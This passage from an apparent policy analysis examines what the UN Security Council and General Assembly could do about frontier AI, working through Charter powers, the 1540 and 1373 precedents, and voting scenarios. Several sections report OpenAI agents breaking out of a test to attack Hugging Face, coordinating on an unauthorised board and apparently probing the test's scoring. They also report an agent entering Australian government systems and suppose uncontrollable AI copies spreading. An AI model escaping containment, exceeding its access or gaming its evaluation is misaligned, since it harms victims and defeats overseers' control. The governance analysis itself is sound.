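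The veto of the climate draft was a political decision, and it does not establish that the Charter excludes climate change. According to Crisis Group, the Council had already accepted climate change as a security threat in the Sahel. Twelve members were willing to go further, including the United States, whose ambassador said that only the Council could bring climate risks into peacekeeping. But a general declaration that frontier AI threatens peace would invite the same objections, and this time the United States would probably be among the opponents. A text about one incident or one kind of misuse would be easier to defend. France supported the climate draft in negotiations but did not co-sponsor it, partly because it feared that a veto would set back the whole discussion. The same concern would be a good reason not to force a vote on AI too soon.

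### How members and the Secretary-General see AI

Most Council members already describe AI as a potential threat to international peace and security, according to Security Council Report (2025). Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) found that members were becoming more aware of the problem but had different views of the Council's role.

According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued in September 2026 that AI gives more people access to expertise in computing, biology and chemistry that they could use to cause harm. This is sound legal reasoning, because the Council has long treated the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a threat and imposed duties on states to counter it in Resolution 1540. But the argument covers only misuse, not an AI agent that breaks into a computer system because its test was badly contained.

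Guterres has made a similar distinction. Shortly before the General Assembly's 2026 session, he listed runaway AI among three existential threats, but he did not ask the Council to make rules for it when he spoke in its November debate. He called for common baselines for frontier systems, shared methods of checking risks, and independent oversight, and said that governments should work towards them through the General Assembly's yearly dialogue and scientific panel. When he turned to peace and security, he began with AI on the battlefield and then AI-generated falsehoods, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

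### The Hugging Face and Australian incidents

The UN's scientific panel later described how the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated through an unauthorised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents took part in the exchanges and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

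The direct victim was Hugging Face, and none of the accounts mentions injuries or damage to public services. OpenAI had built the agents and was running the test, so it was responsible in the ordinary sense. There is no evidence that any government ordered the attack.

The victim of the June breach of the Medicare statistics site was the Australian government. Individuals may also have been victims if their information was in the non-public files the agent reached, but press accounts do not describe what those files contained. OpenAI developed the agent, but the accounts do not make clear what task it was carrying out or who assigned that task. Whether the United States bears any legal responsibility for an American company's agent is a separate question.

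On these facts, neither incident was a threat to the peace under Article 39. The Council has wide discretion and could have called either one a threat, but only by going well beyond its precedents. Nobody is known to have died, neither incident brought two countries closer to war, and no government is known to have refused to help. The attack on Hugging Face was also largely an American matter, because American authorities had jurisdiction over OpenAI and could investigate it themselves.

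The Australian incident is a better candidate for Chapter VI because the agent crossed a border and entered a government's own system. Article 35 allows any UN member to bring the Council a dispute or a situation that might lead to international friction, so Australia could have done this without a Council seat. Under Article 34, the Council can investigate whether such a situation is likely to endanger peace. But Albanese announced the breach to reporters, and nothing suggests that Australia and the United States, which are close allies, have quarrelled over it. Without a serious quarrel, the incident probably does not meet the standard of Chapter VI either.

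Chapter VI has an advantage for a state in Australia's position, because parties to a dispute are supposed to abstain from votes under it. The United States should therefore not be able to veto a recommendation about a dispute with Australia. In practice, it could claim that the matter was only a "situation", to which the rule does not apply. The permanent members also declared in 1945 that they could veto a decision to investigate.

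The argument that the Council has the power to act is stronger if it considers the incidents together, since Anthropic also reported four of its own. The Council's Ebola determination likewise concerned the extent of the outbreak, not any single infection. But an epidemic keeps growing until somebody intervenes, whereas these intrusions ended without the Council's help.

### What would change the answer

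Several changes in the facts would bring an incident within Article 39. The clearest would be an AI agent getting into another country's nuclear command or early-warning systems. Even if it did no damage, the government that found it might suspect an attack and prepare to retaliate. The threat would then be war between states, which the Charter was written to prevent.

Large-scale harm could also bring a case within the Council's powers. If AI agents shut down hospitals or power grids in several countries, the Council could follow its reasoning on Ebola, especially if the affected governments asked for help. If the host government knew that its company had lost control of a system, and then hid this or refused to stop it, the case would be closer to the Taliban precedent. If a government had ordered the intrusion, the case would be an ordinary dispute about a hostile act by a state.

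The Council's powers would be most useful if copies of an AI system were running in many countries and its developer could no longer shut them down. Every government would have to find and disconnect the copies on its own territory, and a binding Council decision could require all of them to do so, even if there were no culprit left to punish.

Most of these examples involve harm that has already happened, so they do not show that the Council can act before an irreversible loss of control. Bengio told the Council in September that it faced "an unprecedented threat", according to The Indian Express. The Charter allows the Council to act before a disaster. A threat is by definition something that has not yet happened, and Article 1 lists the prevention of threats among the UN's purposes. The Council's rules on weapons of mass destruction also apply without a prior attack. The difficulty is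 evidence, because governments know what a nuclear weapon does but disagree about how likely AI systems are to escape control permanently. The incidents of 2026 have not settled that disagreement.

### Attribution and the Council's other gaps

The Center on International Cooperation's paper *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, subtitled *Aware but Unwired*, blames the Council's weak response to AI on five gaps:

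- The Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI.
- It does not consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries.
- Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for AI-enabled risks.
- It has not worked out what AI means for an Article 39 determination.
- It has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation and monitoring sanctions.

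Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) reached much the same conclusion six months earlier, that the Council was "not yet wired for purpose". Both diagnoses are persuasive for AI in armed conflict, but the gaps they identify differ greatly in importance for frontier AI. Paying more attention to AI in discussions of particular countries would help in a war where armies use AI to choose targets. It would not cover American or Chinese laboratories, because neither country's AI industry is on the Council's agenda. The lack of expertise is easier to remedy. The scientific panel has already described the Hugging Face attack, and a Council president can invite panel members to speak, as France did with Bengio.

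Attribution is the more serious problem. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The four-day gap made little difference to Hugging Face, which was already defending itself, but it could matter a great deal to a Chinese or American defence ministry deciding whether it was under attack. The best evidence would also probably be in the developer's own records, which the Council has no routine way of obtaining.

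Even after investigators identify the developer, the Council would have to decide whom to hold responsible. It can legally impose sanctions on private groups and companies. But sanctions are meant to change the target's behaviour, and a company that has already stopped its agents and reported the accident may have little left to change. Demanding that the host state improve its supervision would make more sense, but this would require the cooperation of a government that may have a veto.

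The Center recommends that the Council clarify how AI relates to Article 39. Members could do this without naming a company or country, for example by stating that concealing a dangerous loss of control would count towards a determination. This would give host states some warning. But the American government could share the concern Russia raised in 2021 that a general statement might later justify putting a particular country on the agenda.

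### Whether the Council's debates make law

The Center also claims that the Council's debates contribute to customary international law, which requires both a general practice and a belief that the practice is legally required. The International Court held in 1969 that the practice should be extensive and virtually uniform, including among the states whose interests are specially affected. Speeches can be evidence of both the practice and the belief, so the Center is right that debates may contribute.

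Its best example is human control over the use of force. In November 2026, India's ambassador said that human judgment had to remain central to autonomous weapons and that humans must always bear responsibility for them, according to ETV Bharat. Guterres said much the same. India wanted to handle the matter under the existing weapons convention, while Guterres again called for talks on a binding treaty. His appeal suggests that he does not think existing law is enough, although treaties sometimes record rules that already exist. Armies would also have to follow the principle in practice, but he told the same meeting that algorithms were reportedly shaping decisions about whom to kill.

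There is even less basis for a customary rule on frontier AI, because governments have not agreed on any rule about testing, licensing or reporting that they could follow out of legal duty. The United States, one of the two states most affected, openly rejects global regulation. Under the usual doctrine, a state that keeps objecting while a custom forms is not bound by it, so Kratsios's speeches would help exempt the United States even if every other government agreed to the rule.

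The Center also claims, more modestly, that repetition makes some positions harder to defend politically. This may be true for smaller states, but the United States went from supporting a global consensus in 2024 to rejecting global governance in 2025 without any obvious penalty.

The debates may have more effect on the Council's own mandate. Lawyers interpret a treaty partly by how its members apply it, and Pobjie uses the Council's resolutions on epidemics to argue that "international peace and security" now covers more than military danger. Meetings are weaker evidence than resolutions, and the Stimson Center reports that UN members are divided on whether the Council should have any role in governing AI. Still, even Kratsios, who opposed the Council making rules about AI, accepted that it may discuss the subject when he told it to share best practices.

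## What the Council could adopt, and whom it would bind

Under the Charter, the Council can respond to frontier AI with anything from inviting a scientist to speak to ordering states to halt the training of a model, if enough members vote for it and no permanent member vetoes it where a veto applies. The table lists seven options, roughly from weakest to strongest. The likely objectors are inferred from what governments have said on related questions, because no draft on any of these options is known to have reached a vote.

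| Option | Legal basis | Votes needed | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular briefings by the scientific panel | Rule 39 of the Council's rules of procedure, on inviting outside speakers | Nine, with no veto; usually no vote is held | Russia, perhaps the United States |
| Presidential statement on frontier AI | The Council's own practice | Agreement of all fifteen | United States, Russia |
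| AI experts on sanctions and counter-terrorism panels | The resolutions that set up each panel | Nine and no veto, to change a panel's mandate | Russia |
| Request for incident reports | Chapter VI, or the Council's general responsibility under Article 24 | Nine and no veto | United States, Russia |
| Ban on helping non-state actors build weapons of mass destruction with AI | Chapter VII | Nine and no veto | Russia and China, over details; the United States, if it regulates developers |
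| New committee on AI | Article 29, on subsidiary bodies | In practice, nine and no veto | United States, Russia |
| Duty on host states to license or pause training | Chapter VII | Nine and no veto | United States almost certainly; China and Russia probably |

### Briefings by the scientific panel

The scientific panel reports once a year to the General Assembly's global dialogue and is not required to report to the Council. But the Council could invite the panel's co-chairs to speak regularly, for example twice a year. According to Security Council Report, in September 2025 Slovenia asked for regular briefings on AI by the Secretary-General, and Somalia asked for regular monitoring of new threats.

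Russia would probably object. In 2024 it told the Council that it did not support regular meetings to raise awareness of information security, and it could add that the panel's mandate covers only non-military AI. That limit would matter in a debate about drones, but not in one about a company's agents escaping from a test.

Security Council Report also recommends an informal expert group on technology. One or two members could start it without a vote. Britain began a similar group on the protection of civilians in 2009, and Germany and others began one on climate in 2020. Diplomats in these groups hear from specialists before they negotiate, and such briefings on technology would help small missions most.

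Elected members could also agree to carry the subject from one presidency to the next. Ireland, Kenya and Mexico did this for women, peace and security in 2021, and more than 20 current and former members later endorsed their commitments. Zimbabwe, Austria and Bahrain are due to preside in turn from June to August 2027 and could do the same for AI.

A Council member can raise a particular incident under "any other business", a standing item in the Council's closed consultations. Estonia, Britain and the United States did this in March 2020 after a cyberattack on Georgia. A member friendly to Australia could have raised the breach of Australia's Medicare site in the same way, without creating a public record that could embarrass Washington.

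In briefings, Council members would hear about an incident from independent scientists as well as from the company responsible. The briefings would not require any government or company to act.

### A presidential statement

The negotiations over the Swiss text of October 2024 suggest how little all fifteen members would accept in a presidential statement. Early drafts encouraged the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in his reports on particular conflicts, and mentioned expert advice and partnerships with scientists. Security Council Report found that negotiators removed all of this. They also dropped a commitment to "anticipate" the effects of science, leaving only a promise to take those effects into account.

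A statement on frontier AI would probably shrink in the same way. The United States could accept a line about sharing best practices, which Kratsios asked for, but not one about international oversight. Russia would resist wording that made AI a regular subject for the Council. The final text would likely recognise opportunities and risks and express concern about terrorists.

Even a vague statement can become useful later. In January 1992, at a meeting of heads of state and government, the Council declared in a presidential statement that the spread of weapons of mass destruction threatened international peace and security. According to Chatham House, a British research institute, the Council followed that precedent when it adopted binding rules on the subject in 2004. So a sentence recognising that loss of control over an AI system could threaten international peace would be worth more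 than several paragraphs of best practices. American lawyers would also recognise the sentence's importance and try to remove it.

The 1992 statement led to a binding resolution only after twelve years. The Council took even longer to adopt a general resolution of any kind on small arms. It first debated them as a separate subject in 1999, issued six presidential statements by 2007 and adopted the resolution in 2013. That pace would be far too slow for frontier models.

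### AI experts on existing panels

Most of the Council's sanctions committees already have a panel of independent experts who investigate illegal arms shipments, hidden money and other violations, and these experts have come across military AI. In March 2021 a panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, may have found and attacked targets there without human intervention. The finding remains contested, according to *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, a study by the Italian academic Nicolini.

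Adding AI specialists would help these panels find out whether sanctioned groups use models to move money, forge documents or plan attacks. The Council could add this task to a panel's mandate when it renews the panel. The permanent members may want the renewal for other reasons, so a veto is less likely than on a separate AI resolution. The idea also has support from different sides, since in 2025 Denmark pointed to AI's potential for monitoring sanctions and China asked the Council to prioritize the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals.

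Russia is the most likely opponent. In August 2025 it objected to "artificially introducing" digital development and information security into the work of the 1540 Committee, which monitors controls on weapons of mass destruction, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee* (2025). Russia might object less to a specialist on a terrorism panel, because the link to the panel's existing work is clearer.

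This option would give the Council better information about armed groups and countries under sanctions. It would not cover frontier developers, because no sanctions panel has a mandate to examine a company in California or Hangzhou.

### A request for incident reports

The Council could ask every government to tell the Secretary-General when an AI system developed or run on its territory causes serious harm or escapes control. It could word this as a recommendation or a binding decision, and either needs nine votes and no veto.

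The softer wording may work better than it sounds. In 2004 the Council only "called upon" states to report to the 1540 Committee on their controls on weapons of mass destruction. By August 2025, 185 of the 193 UN members had done so. But a government reveals little by listing its laws. A report on an AI incident could expose a failure at an important national company or reveal to rivals what the company's models can do, so governments would probably submit fewer of these reports and be less frank in them.

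Russia has argued that threats in the information space are hard to trace, and that until this changes, Council discussions may become "another exchange of unsubstantiated allegations". This argument has some force when one state accuses another, but much less when a host state reports on its own developers, because it can demand their records. The United States would instead object that it already has an incident channel with China and doesn't want a global one.

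A simpler version would use the directory of government contacts for serious computer incidents that the UN launched in 2024. The directory grew out of talks in the General Assembly, and more than 120 countries had joined by October 2025. Russia itself promoted it in the Council in September 2024, after thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon. The Council could call upon states to use the same contacts for AI incidents. Australia can already telephone Washington, but countries with weaker ties to the United States would benefit because they would at least know whom to call.

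### Resolution 1373: duties for every state

A binding ban on helping terrorists and other private groups build weapons with AI would be a much bigger step, and it has two close precedents.

The earlier one is Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted unanimously on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on the United States. Until then the Council had mostly used Chapter VII against particular countries or groups. Resolution 1373 named no country and had no end date. It required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them safe haven and bring them to justice. The Council took several of these duties from a 1999 treaty that only a handful of governments had ratified, and made them binding on every state.

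The Council also set up the Counter-Terrorism Committee, with all fifteen Council members on it, and called upon states to report to it within 90 days. Anyone who wanted a fast rule on AI could copy this structure of general duties, a committee and national reports. The resolution's main flaw was that it did not define terrorism.

### Resolution 1540: the closest model

Two and a half years later the Council used the same structure for weapons of mass destruction and avoided that flaw. President George W. Bush told the General Assembly in 2003 that the United States would seek a resolution against private trafficking in such weapons. According to *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, the permanent members discussed an American draft among themselves for months before they showed it to the elected members. The Council adopted Resolution 1540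 unanimously on 28 April 2004.

In the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004), acting under Chapter VII, the Council decided that all states shall:

- give no support of any kind to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them;
- adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to do these things, or to attempt, assist or finance them;
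- control the weapons and related materials at home, by accounting for them, securing them physically, policing borders and restricting exports.

A "non-state actor" is any person or organisation acting without the lawful authority of a state. Datan (2005) points out in *Security Council Resolution 1540* that the duties therefore do not depend on a definition of "terrorist". If nobody outside a government may have the weapon, it doesn't matter whether a government calls a group terrorists or freedom fighters.

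The resolution passed largely because of the same definition. It required every state to restrain private groups but did not restrict the permanent members' nuclear arsenals, because those weapons are under the lawful authority of a state. The Council also stated that the resolution did not change any state's rights or obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises those five states as nuclear powers. All five feared that terrorists might get a nuclear weapon. Datan describes how the draft narrowed from a broad plan against proliferation to a code of conduct that the five could agree on.

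Other states also benefited, because each could write the required laws according to its own national procedures, and the Council invited richer states to help those that lacked lawyers, equipment or money.

### What Resolution 1540 has achieved

All fifteen Council members sit on the 1540 Committee, and a small group of experts assists them. The Committee can read reports, match requests for help with offers, and train officials, but it does not conduct inspections or impose punishments. The Council created it for two years and in 2022 unanimously renewed it for ten, according to the UAE Mission to the UN.

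Besides the 185 reports, 48 states have sent the committee national action plans, and 24 have made 33 requests for help. By August 2025, 156 states had named an official as a point of contact, according to the 1540 Committee (2025). Between then and March 2026, the committee took part in 26 outreach events and published its first technical guide on export controls, according to the *1540er* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

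These figures count documents, contacts and meetings, so they are good evidence that governments accept the resolution but weak evidence that it keeps weapons from terrorists. Only about a quarter of UN members have produced an action plan in more than twenty years. Terrorists had not carried out a nuclear attack before 2004 either, so the absence of one since then does little to show that the resolution works.

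Disputes among its members have also hampered the committee. It had no agreed work programme for 2025, and several expert posts were vacant. The United States accused Russia of keeping the experts away from events on sensitive subjects, including the creation of synthetic pathogens, and accused China of blocking the work programme in a dispute over export controls. China rejected the accusation. The United States, as Council president for March 2026, gave the committee's annual report itself because of the long delay in choosing committee chairs.

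A ban on AI-designed biological weapons would give the same committee more work on pathogens and probably on export controls, the two subjects on which it is already stuck. The ban would bind states as soon as the Council adopted it, but the committee might then spend years arguing about what it required them to do.

### Was the Council legislating?

Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, required states to change their criminal law without having negotiated or signed a treaty. The main objection was that the Council's fifteen members were writing laws for every state. India and Pakistan both made this argument in a public debate six days before the vote, but Pakistan, then an elected member, still voted for the resolution.

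The reply is that UN members gave the Council this power when they joined, and that a single country with no controls could have supplied the enemies of every other country. The Council also limited the intrusion by protecting existing treaties and leaving the details to national parliaments. Almost every state has since reported, which supports the reply. In 2014 the Council imposed another set of general duties, concerning people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups.

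Governments still raise this objection, including about technology. In the Council's 2024 debate on cyber threats, Egypt said that the Council "should not be utilized as a legislative body". Switzerland, then an elected member, said that developing rules of behaviour was the General Assembly's job. Security Council Report found only one state, Mozambique, that explicitly suggested a norm-setting role for the Council.

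The Council's case for legislating is strongest when the danger is urgent, the duty is simple and nearly everyone already accepts it. A ban on helping terrorists make a pathogen meets those conditions, but detailed standards for training a model do not.

### Extending Resolution 1540 to AI

Morocco suggested in September 2025 that the Council consider an approach like Resolution 1540 for AI capabilities in the hands of terrorists and other non-state actors. *New technologies and AI* (Punzi, 2024), the fullest academic version of the idea, had already proposed widening the resolution to cover AI's effects on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction, with guidelines to help states carry this out.

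Punzi describes two ways AI could be involved with weapons of mass destruction. It could steer one, in which case the resolution already applies, because an unmanned system specially designed to deliver such weapons counts as a "means of delivery". It could also act as a weapon of mass destruction itself, either by making ordinary ones easier to build or by causing mass disruption, for example through disinformation.

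The strongest part of the proposal is its concern that AI could make weapons easier to build. When Punzi wrote, OpenAI rated this risk as low because it judged that its models offered little more than a search engine, but that rating dates from 2023 and applies to much weaker systems than today's. Including disinformation is a mistake. False news does serious harm, but if the Council put it in the same category as nerve gas, governments would have a new excuse to arrest journalists.

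There is also a dispute about what the present text already covers. Punzi thinks it leaves out dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. Nicolini goes further and argues that AI falls outside the resolution altogether, because AI improves delivery systems without being one and "related materials" has always meant things like toxins, precursors and specialised equipment.

Both readings seem too narrow. The duty to outlaw assistance does not depend on the tool, so it already covers a person who knowingly uses a chatbot to help a terrorist make a nerve agent. And "related materials" includes any technology on a national control list that "could be used" to design or produce the weapons, a description that fits dual-use technology. A government could therefore bring a dangerous model within its own duties by adding it to its export control list. The United States came close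 to this in January 2025, when it issued a rule controlling the export of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. Nicolini is right that no general state practice treats AI this way, so a new text would still help remove doubt.

The usefulness of such a resolution would depend on its wording. A narrow version would forbid people to use AI to help non-state actors build these weapons. Most governments could vote for it, but it would add little to what they already have to prohibit. A broader version would oblige every state to make developers test their models for dangerous knowledge and block it before release. That would change what companies do, but the United States would oppose it. China might object as well, since several of its developers publish models that anyone can download and alter.

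Resolution 1540's distinction between states and non-state actors, which made it acceptable, also works differently for AI. In 2004 the permanent members' dangerous technology belonged to their governments, and "non-state actors" meant terrorists and smugglers. Frontier models belong to private companies, so if the Council banned non-state actors from possessing dangerous AI systems, OpenAI and DeepSeek could not own their own products. Drafters would have to limit the ban to activity aimed at making weapons and still allow possession of powerful models, which is what the permanent members would want.

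An extension of Resolution 1540 would therefore not cover loss of control. OpenAI was testing its own model when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents were not trying to make a weapon, and nobody was trying to give them one. Resolution 1540 contains no duty to test a system before use, contain it or shut it down. Its closest duty is to account for and secure dangerous materials. An AI version of that duty could require developers to protect their models against theft, but a well-guarded model can still misbehave on its owner's computers or get out through an internet connection that the owner failed to close.

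The next good opportunity for an extension is the comprehensive review of Resolution 1540 in 2027. South Korea has already asked whether the committee's checklist for recording national controls, which was last revised in 2017, still fits the technology. Adding questions about AI to that checklist would require only the consent of the committee's members, not a new resolution. Nicolini expects technologically advanced states to resist anything more ambitious.

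### A new committee on AI

Article 29 allows the Council to create the subsidiary bodies it needs. It appears in the Charter under the heading "Procedure", and procedural decisions cannot be vetoed, so nine members could arguably set up a committee over a permanent member's objection. In 1959 the Council's president treated the creation of a subcommittee on Laos as procedural and declared it adopted despite a Soviet vote against it. But the Council usually creates committees in resolutions that also contain substantive duties, and those resolutions can be vetoed. A permanent member would also probably insist that creating a body able to question its companies was a substantive decision.

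The United States would see such a committee as the start of the global governance that Kratsios rejected. Russia has opposed making AI a separate subject. Even if both abstained, they would sit on the committee, since these bodies normally include all fifteen Council members and work by consensus. One or two unwilling members can obstruct a work programme without casting a veto, as the 1540 Committee shows.

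A committee would still help, because it would have staff, keep records and follow up on incidents after a Council president's one-month term had ended, which nobody does now. An informal expert group could do the first part of this work without the permanent members' consent, so the committee's supporters would do better to start with one and ask for a formal body after an incident had changed a permanent member's mind.

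### Binding duties to license or pause training

The strongest option is an order to the states where developers work. The Council could decide under Chapter VII that every state must require a license to train models above a certain size or capability. In an emergency, it could demand that one state suspend a company's training run until experts had examined it.

Neither would be entirely new in form. Resolution 1540 already requires governments to regulate private industry at home. In July 2006 the Council demanded, under Article 40, that Iran suspend its uranium enrichment. Fourteen members voted for that resolution, and Qatar voted against it but, as an elected member, had no veto. Iran kept enriching, and the Council imposed sanctions in December.

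If the order were applied to AI, it would constrain states that hold vetoes. The United States would almost certainly veto it. China might accept licences in principle, because it already regulates AI at home, but it would probably reject a threshold if it suspected that Washington had designed it to keep China behind. Russia would object to the precedent. India and Argentina would also object, from outside the Council, and some elected members might listen to them.

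Nicolini suggests a new resolution that would regulate dual-use software, require states to control access to the cloud computing used to train AI, and create international oversight of private developers. She says this would need consensus in the Council and could take years. Formally, a resolution needs only nine votes and no veto, but for a text like this that hardly differs from needing consensus.

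Suppose, after some disaster, the United States and China both let the Council impose a licensing duty. American and Chinese regulators would still have to write the rules, issue the licences and inspect the companies. If either government later stopped doing so, the Council could punish it only by adopting another resolution, which that government could veto. A permanent member's compliance with a binding duty would therefore depend on its continuing consent almost as much as its compliance with a voluntary promise does. The duty would have more effect on host states without a veto, such as South Korea or Canada.

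### Four hypothetical votes

The votes in this table are invented. They show how the same rules produce very different results depending on who is unhappy.

| Hypothetical proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every state must license frontier training | 14 | 1 permanent member (United States) | 0 | Fails, because of the veto |
| Every state must outlaw the use of AI to help non-state actors build biological weapons | 12 | 0 | 3 permanent members (China, Russia, United States) | Passes and binds all states |
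| Procedural motion to invite the scientific panel's co-chairs to speak | 9 | 2 permanent members (Russia, United States) | 4 | Passes, because the veto does not apply |
| US–Chinese text defining serious AI incidents | 8 | 0 | 7 elected members | Fails, one vote short |

In the second vote, the three permanent members that abstained would have to obey a rule they had not supported. Abstaining is therefore a concession, and a government would make it only if the duty were a light burden. An American ambassador could quite easily explain an abstention on biological weapons at home, but it would be much harder to explain one that let the UN decide whether an American company could train its next model.

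In the fourth vote, elected members defeat the great powers by refusing to act, but they cannot impose a rule on a host state this way.

The options most likely to pass are therefore those that least constrain the states hosting AI developers. Briefings need nine votes and oblige nobody to act. Better expert panels would monitor armed groups and sanctioned countries. The narrow weapons ban would bind the United States and China, but mainly to punish people they already want to punish. A licensing duty would reach the developers themselves, but it needs the consent of the two governments that host most of them. The Council could plausibly adopt a rule on terrorists and pathogens within weeks of a serious scare, but that rule would not have affected the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped.

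## What states can do through the General Assembly

The General Assembly can take up a subject even if a veto has blocked action on it in the Security Council. All 193 UN members sit in the Assembly, and none has a veto there. Through it, they can debate AI at any time, recommend what governments should do and set up new UN bodies, but they cannot order a state to do anything. They have already created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting on how to govern it.

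### What the Charter allows

Under Article 10 of the Charter, the Assembly can discuss anything within the UN's scope and make recommendations to states, the Council or both. Article 11 lets any UN member bring a question of peace and security to the Assembly, which can alert the Council to a situation likely to endanger peace. If the question requires "action", the Assembly must refer it to the Council. In a 1962 opinion on peacekeeping costs, the International Court of Justice held that "action" means enforcement, so the Assembly can still recommend milder steps by itself.

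Article 13 tasks the Assembly with commissioning studies and encouraging the development of international law. Under Article 14, it can recommend ways to settle any situation, whatever its origin, likely to harm the general welfare or friendly relations between countries. This is a much lower bar than a threat to the peace. The OpenAI agent's breach of Australia's Medicare statistics site was probably too minor for the Council's compulsory powers, but Australia could plausibly have brought it to the Assembly under Article 14.

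The main limit is Article 12, which bars the Assembly from making recommendations about a dispute or situation while the Council is exercising its functions over it, unless the Council asks. The Assembly has long treated this limit as applying only while the Council is actively dealing with the matter, although a literal reading would let the Council block its recommendations by keeping an item on the agenda and doing nothing. In 2004 the International Court accepted that the two bodies could work on the same question in parallel. Article 12 is even less of an obstacle for AI, because the Council has debated AI only as a general theme and has no particular AI dispute before it.

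A recommendation on peace and security needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. Abstentions don't count as votes, so a recommendation can pass with far fewer than 129 of the 193 members in favour. Most other resolutions need only a simple majority.

### Uniting for Peace

The best-known way around a veto dates from the Korean War. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Council in the summer of 1950 when the Council recommended that states help to defend South Korea. The Soviet delegate returned in August and blocked further decisions. The United States and its allies then took a proposal to the Assembly, which adopted it in November as Resolution 377, known as Uniting for Peace. The procedure has four steps:

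1. A permanent member vetoes a draft, and the Council therefore fails to act on what appears to be a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.
2. Any nine Council members vote to call an emergency special session of the Assembly. The vote is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it. A majority of UN members, now 97, can also request a session without the Council.
3. The Assembly meets within 24 hours of the request. If it is already in session, it can take up the matter at once.
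4. By a two-thirds majority, the Assembly recommends collective measures, such as sanctions. It can even recommend armed force, but only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

States used the procedure after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 25 February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft Council resolution that eleven members supported, while China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Two days later the same eleven members voted to call an emergency session of the Assembly. Russia voted against and the same three members abstained, but Russia could not veto the decision. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to deplore Russia's aggression and demand that it withdraw its forces.

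Russia did not withdraw. In September 2022 it claimed to annex four Ukrainian regions, and in October 143 states voted to declare the annexations invalid, but the vote did not reverse them. The session had more effect where other states could act without Russia's cooperation. In April of that year, the Assembly suspended Russia from the UN Human Rights Council, which it could do because it elects that body's members. In November it recommended a register of war damage, which the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the UN, established the following year.

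Support also fell over time. In February 2025 a resolution by Ukraine and its European allies won only 93 votes, and the United States voted against it. An Assembly majority can isolate a government, but sponsors have to gather the votes again for each new resolution.

### A debate after every veto

Since April 2022, the Assembly has also had a rule that a veto by a permanent member automatically leads to a debate. Liechtenstein led the drafting of the rule, Resolution 76/262, which the Assembly adopted without a vote. The Assembly's president must hold a debate on the situation within ten working days of the veto, unless the Assembly is already meeting in an emergency special session on it. The state that cast the veto can speak near the start of the debate but doesn't have to, and the Assembly doesn't have to adopt anything afterwards.

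The first such debate took place in June 2022, after China and Russia had vetoed new sanctions on North Korea. Permanent members have continued to cast vetoes, so the prospect of debate is a weak deterrent. The debates mainly put the vetoing government's reasons, and other governments' replies, on the record. Russia vetoed the climate draft in December 2021, four months before the rule was adopted. The same veto today would lead to an Assembly debate within two weeks.

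### Whether states could use either one for AI

Published records and press accounts show no Council vote on a draft about AI, and therefore no veto, so neither procedure is available yet. To use either one, sponsors would first need nine votes for a draft, because the UN doesn't count a permanent member's negative vote as a veto if the draft would have failed anyway.

A permanent member can also prevent a vote. The United States could refuse to agree to a presidential statement on AI, or persuade the sponsors of a resolution to drop it during negotiations. Neither would lead to an Assembly debate under Resolution 76/262 or meet the terms of Uniting for Peace. Elected members could still insist on a vote, perhaps on a duty to report serious incidents, and make the United States or Russia veto it in public. But a formal defeat could set back the whole subject, as France feared with climate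 change in 2021.

Uniting for Peace would also require an apparent threat to the peace, and the incidents of 2026 were probably not serious enough. States don't have to wait for a veto in the Council to debate AI in the Assembly, because any of them can propose it as an agenda item. An emergency session would mainly add speed and attention.

Speed could be valuable if copies of an AI system were spreading across many countries and the host state vetoed a Council order to disconnect them. The Assembly could meet the next day and recommend that states disconnect them. Most governments would want to do so for their own protection, so it would matter little that the recommendation was not binding. The Assembly would be much less effective if the host state itself had to shut down a valuable model that was harming other people.

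### The Assembly's AI resolutions

The table shows the Assembly's main decisions on AI up to November 2026. Where a vote is given as three numbers, they are votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Date | Decision | Led by | Vote | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2024 | Resolution 78/265 | United States | None needed | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
| 1 July 2024 | Resolution 78/311 | China | None needed | Help for developing countries to build AI capacity |
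| 24 December 2024 | Resolution 79/239 | Netherlands and South Korea | 159–2–5 | Military AI and international law |
| 26 August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 | Costa Rica and Spain | None needed | Rules for the scientific panel and the global dialogue |
| 12 February 2026 | Appointment of the panel | Secretary-General's list | 117–2–2 | Forty members for three years |
| 24 November 2026 | Committee approval of a draft on the panel and dialogue | Russia | 79–57, with 42 or 47 abstentions | UN's role, access to AI, concentration of power |

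The United States and China at first supported each other's resolutions on civilian AI. China was among the 123 co-sponsors of the American resolution, and the United States supported the Chinese one three months later, according to the Associated Press's *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* (2024). The American resolution was mainly about making AI safe and widely available, and the Chinese resolution asked rich countries to help poorer countries catch up. Neither required developers to change how they tested models.

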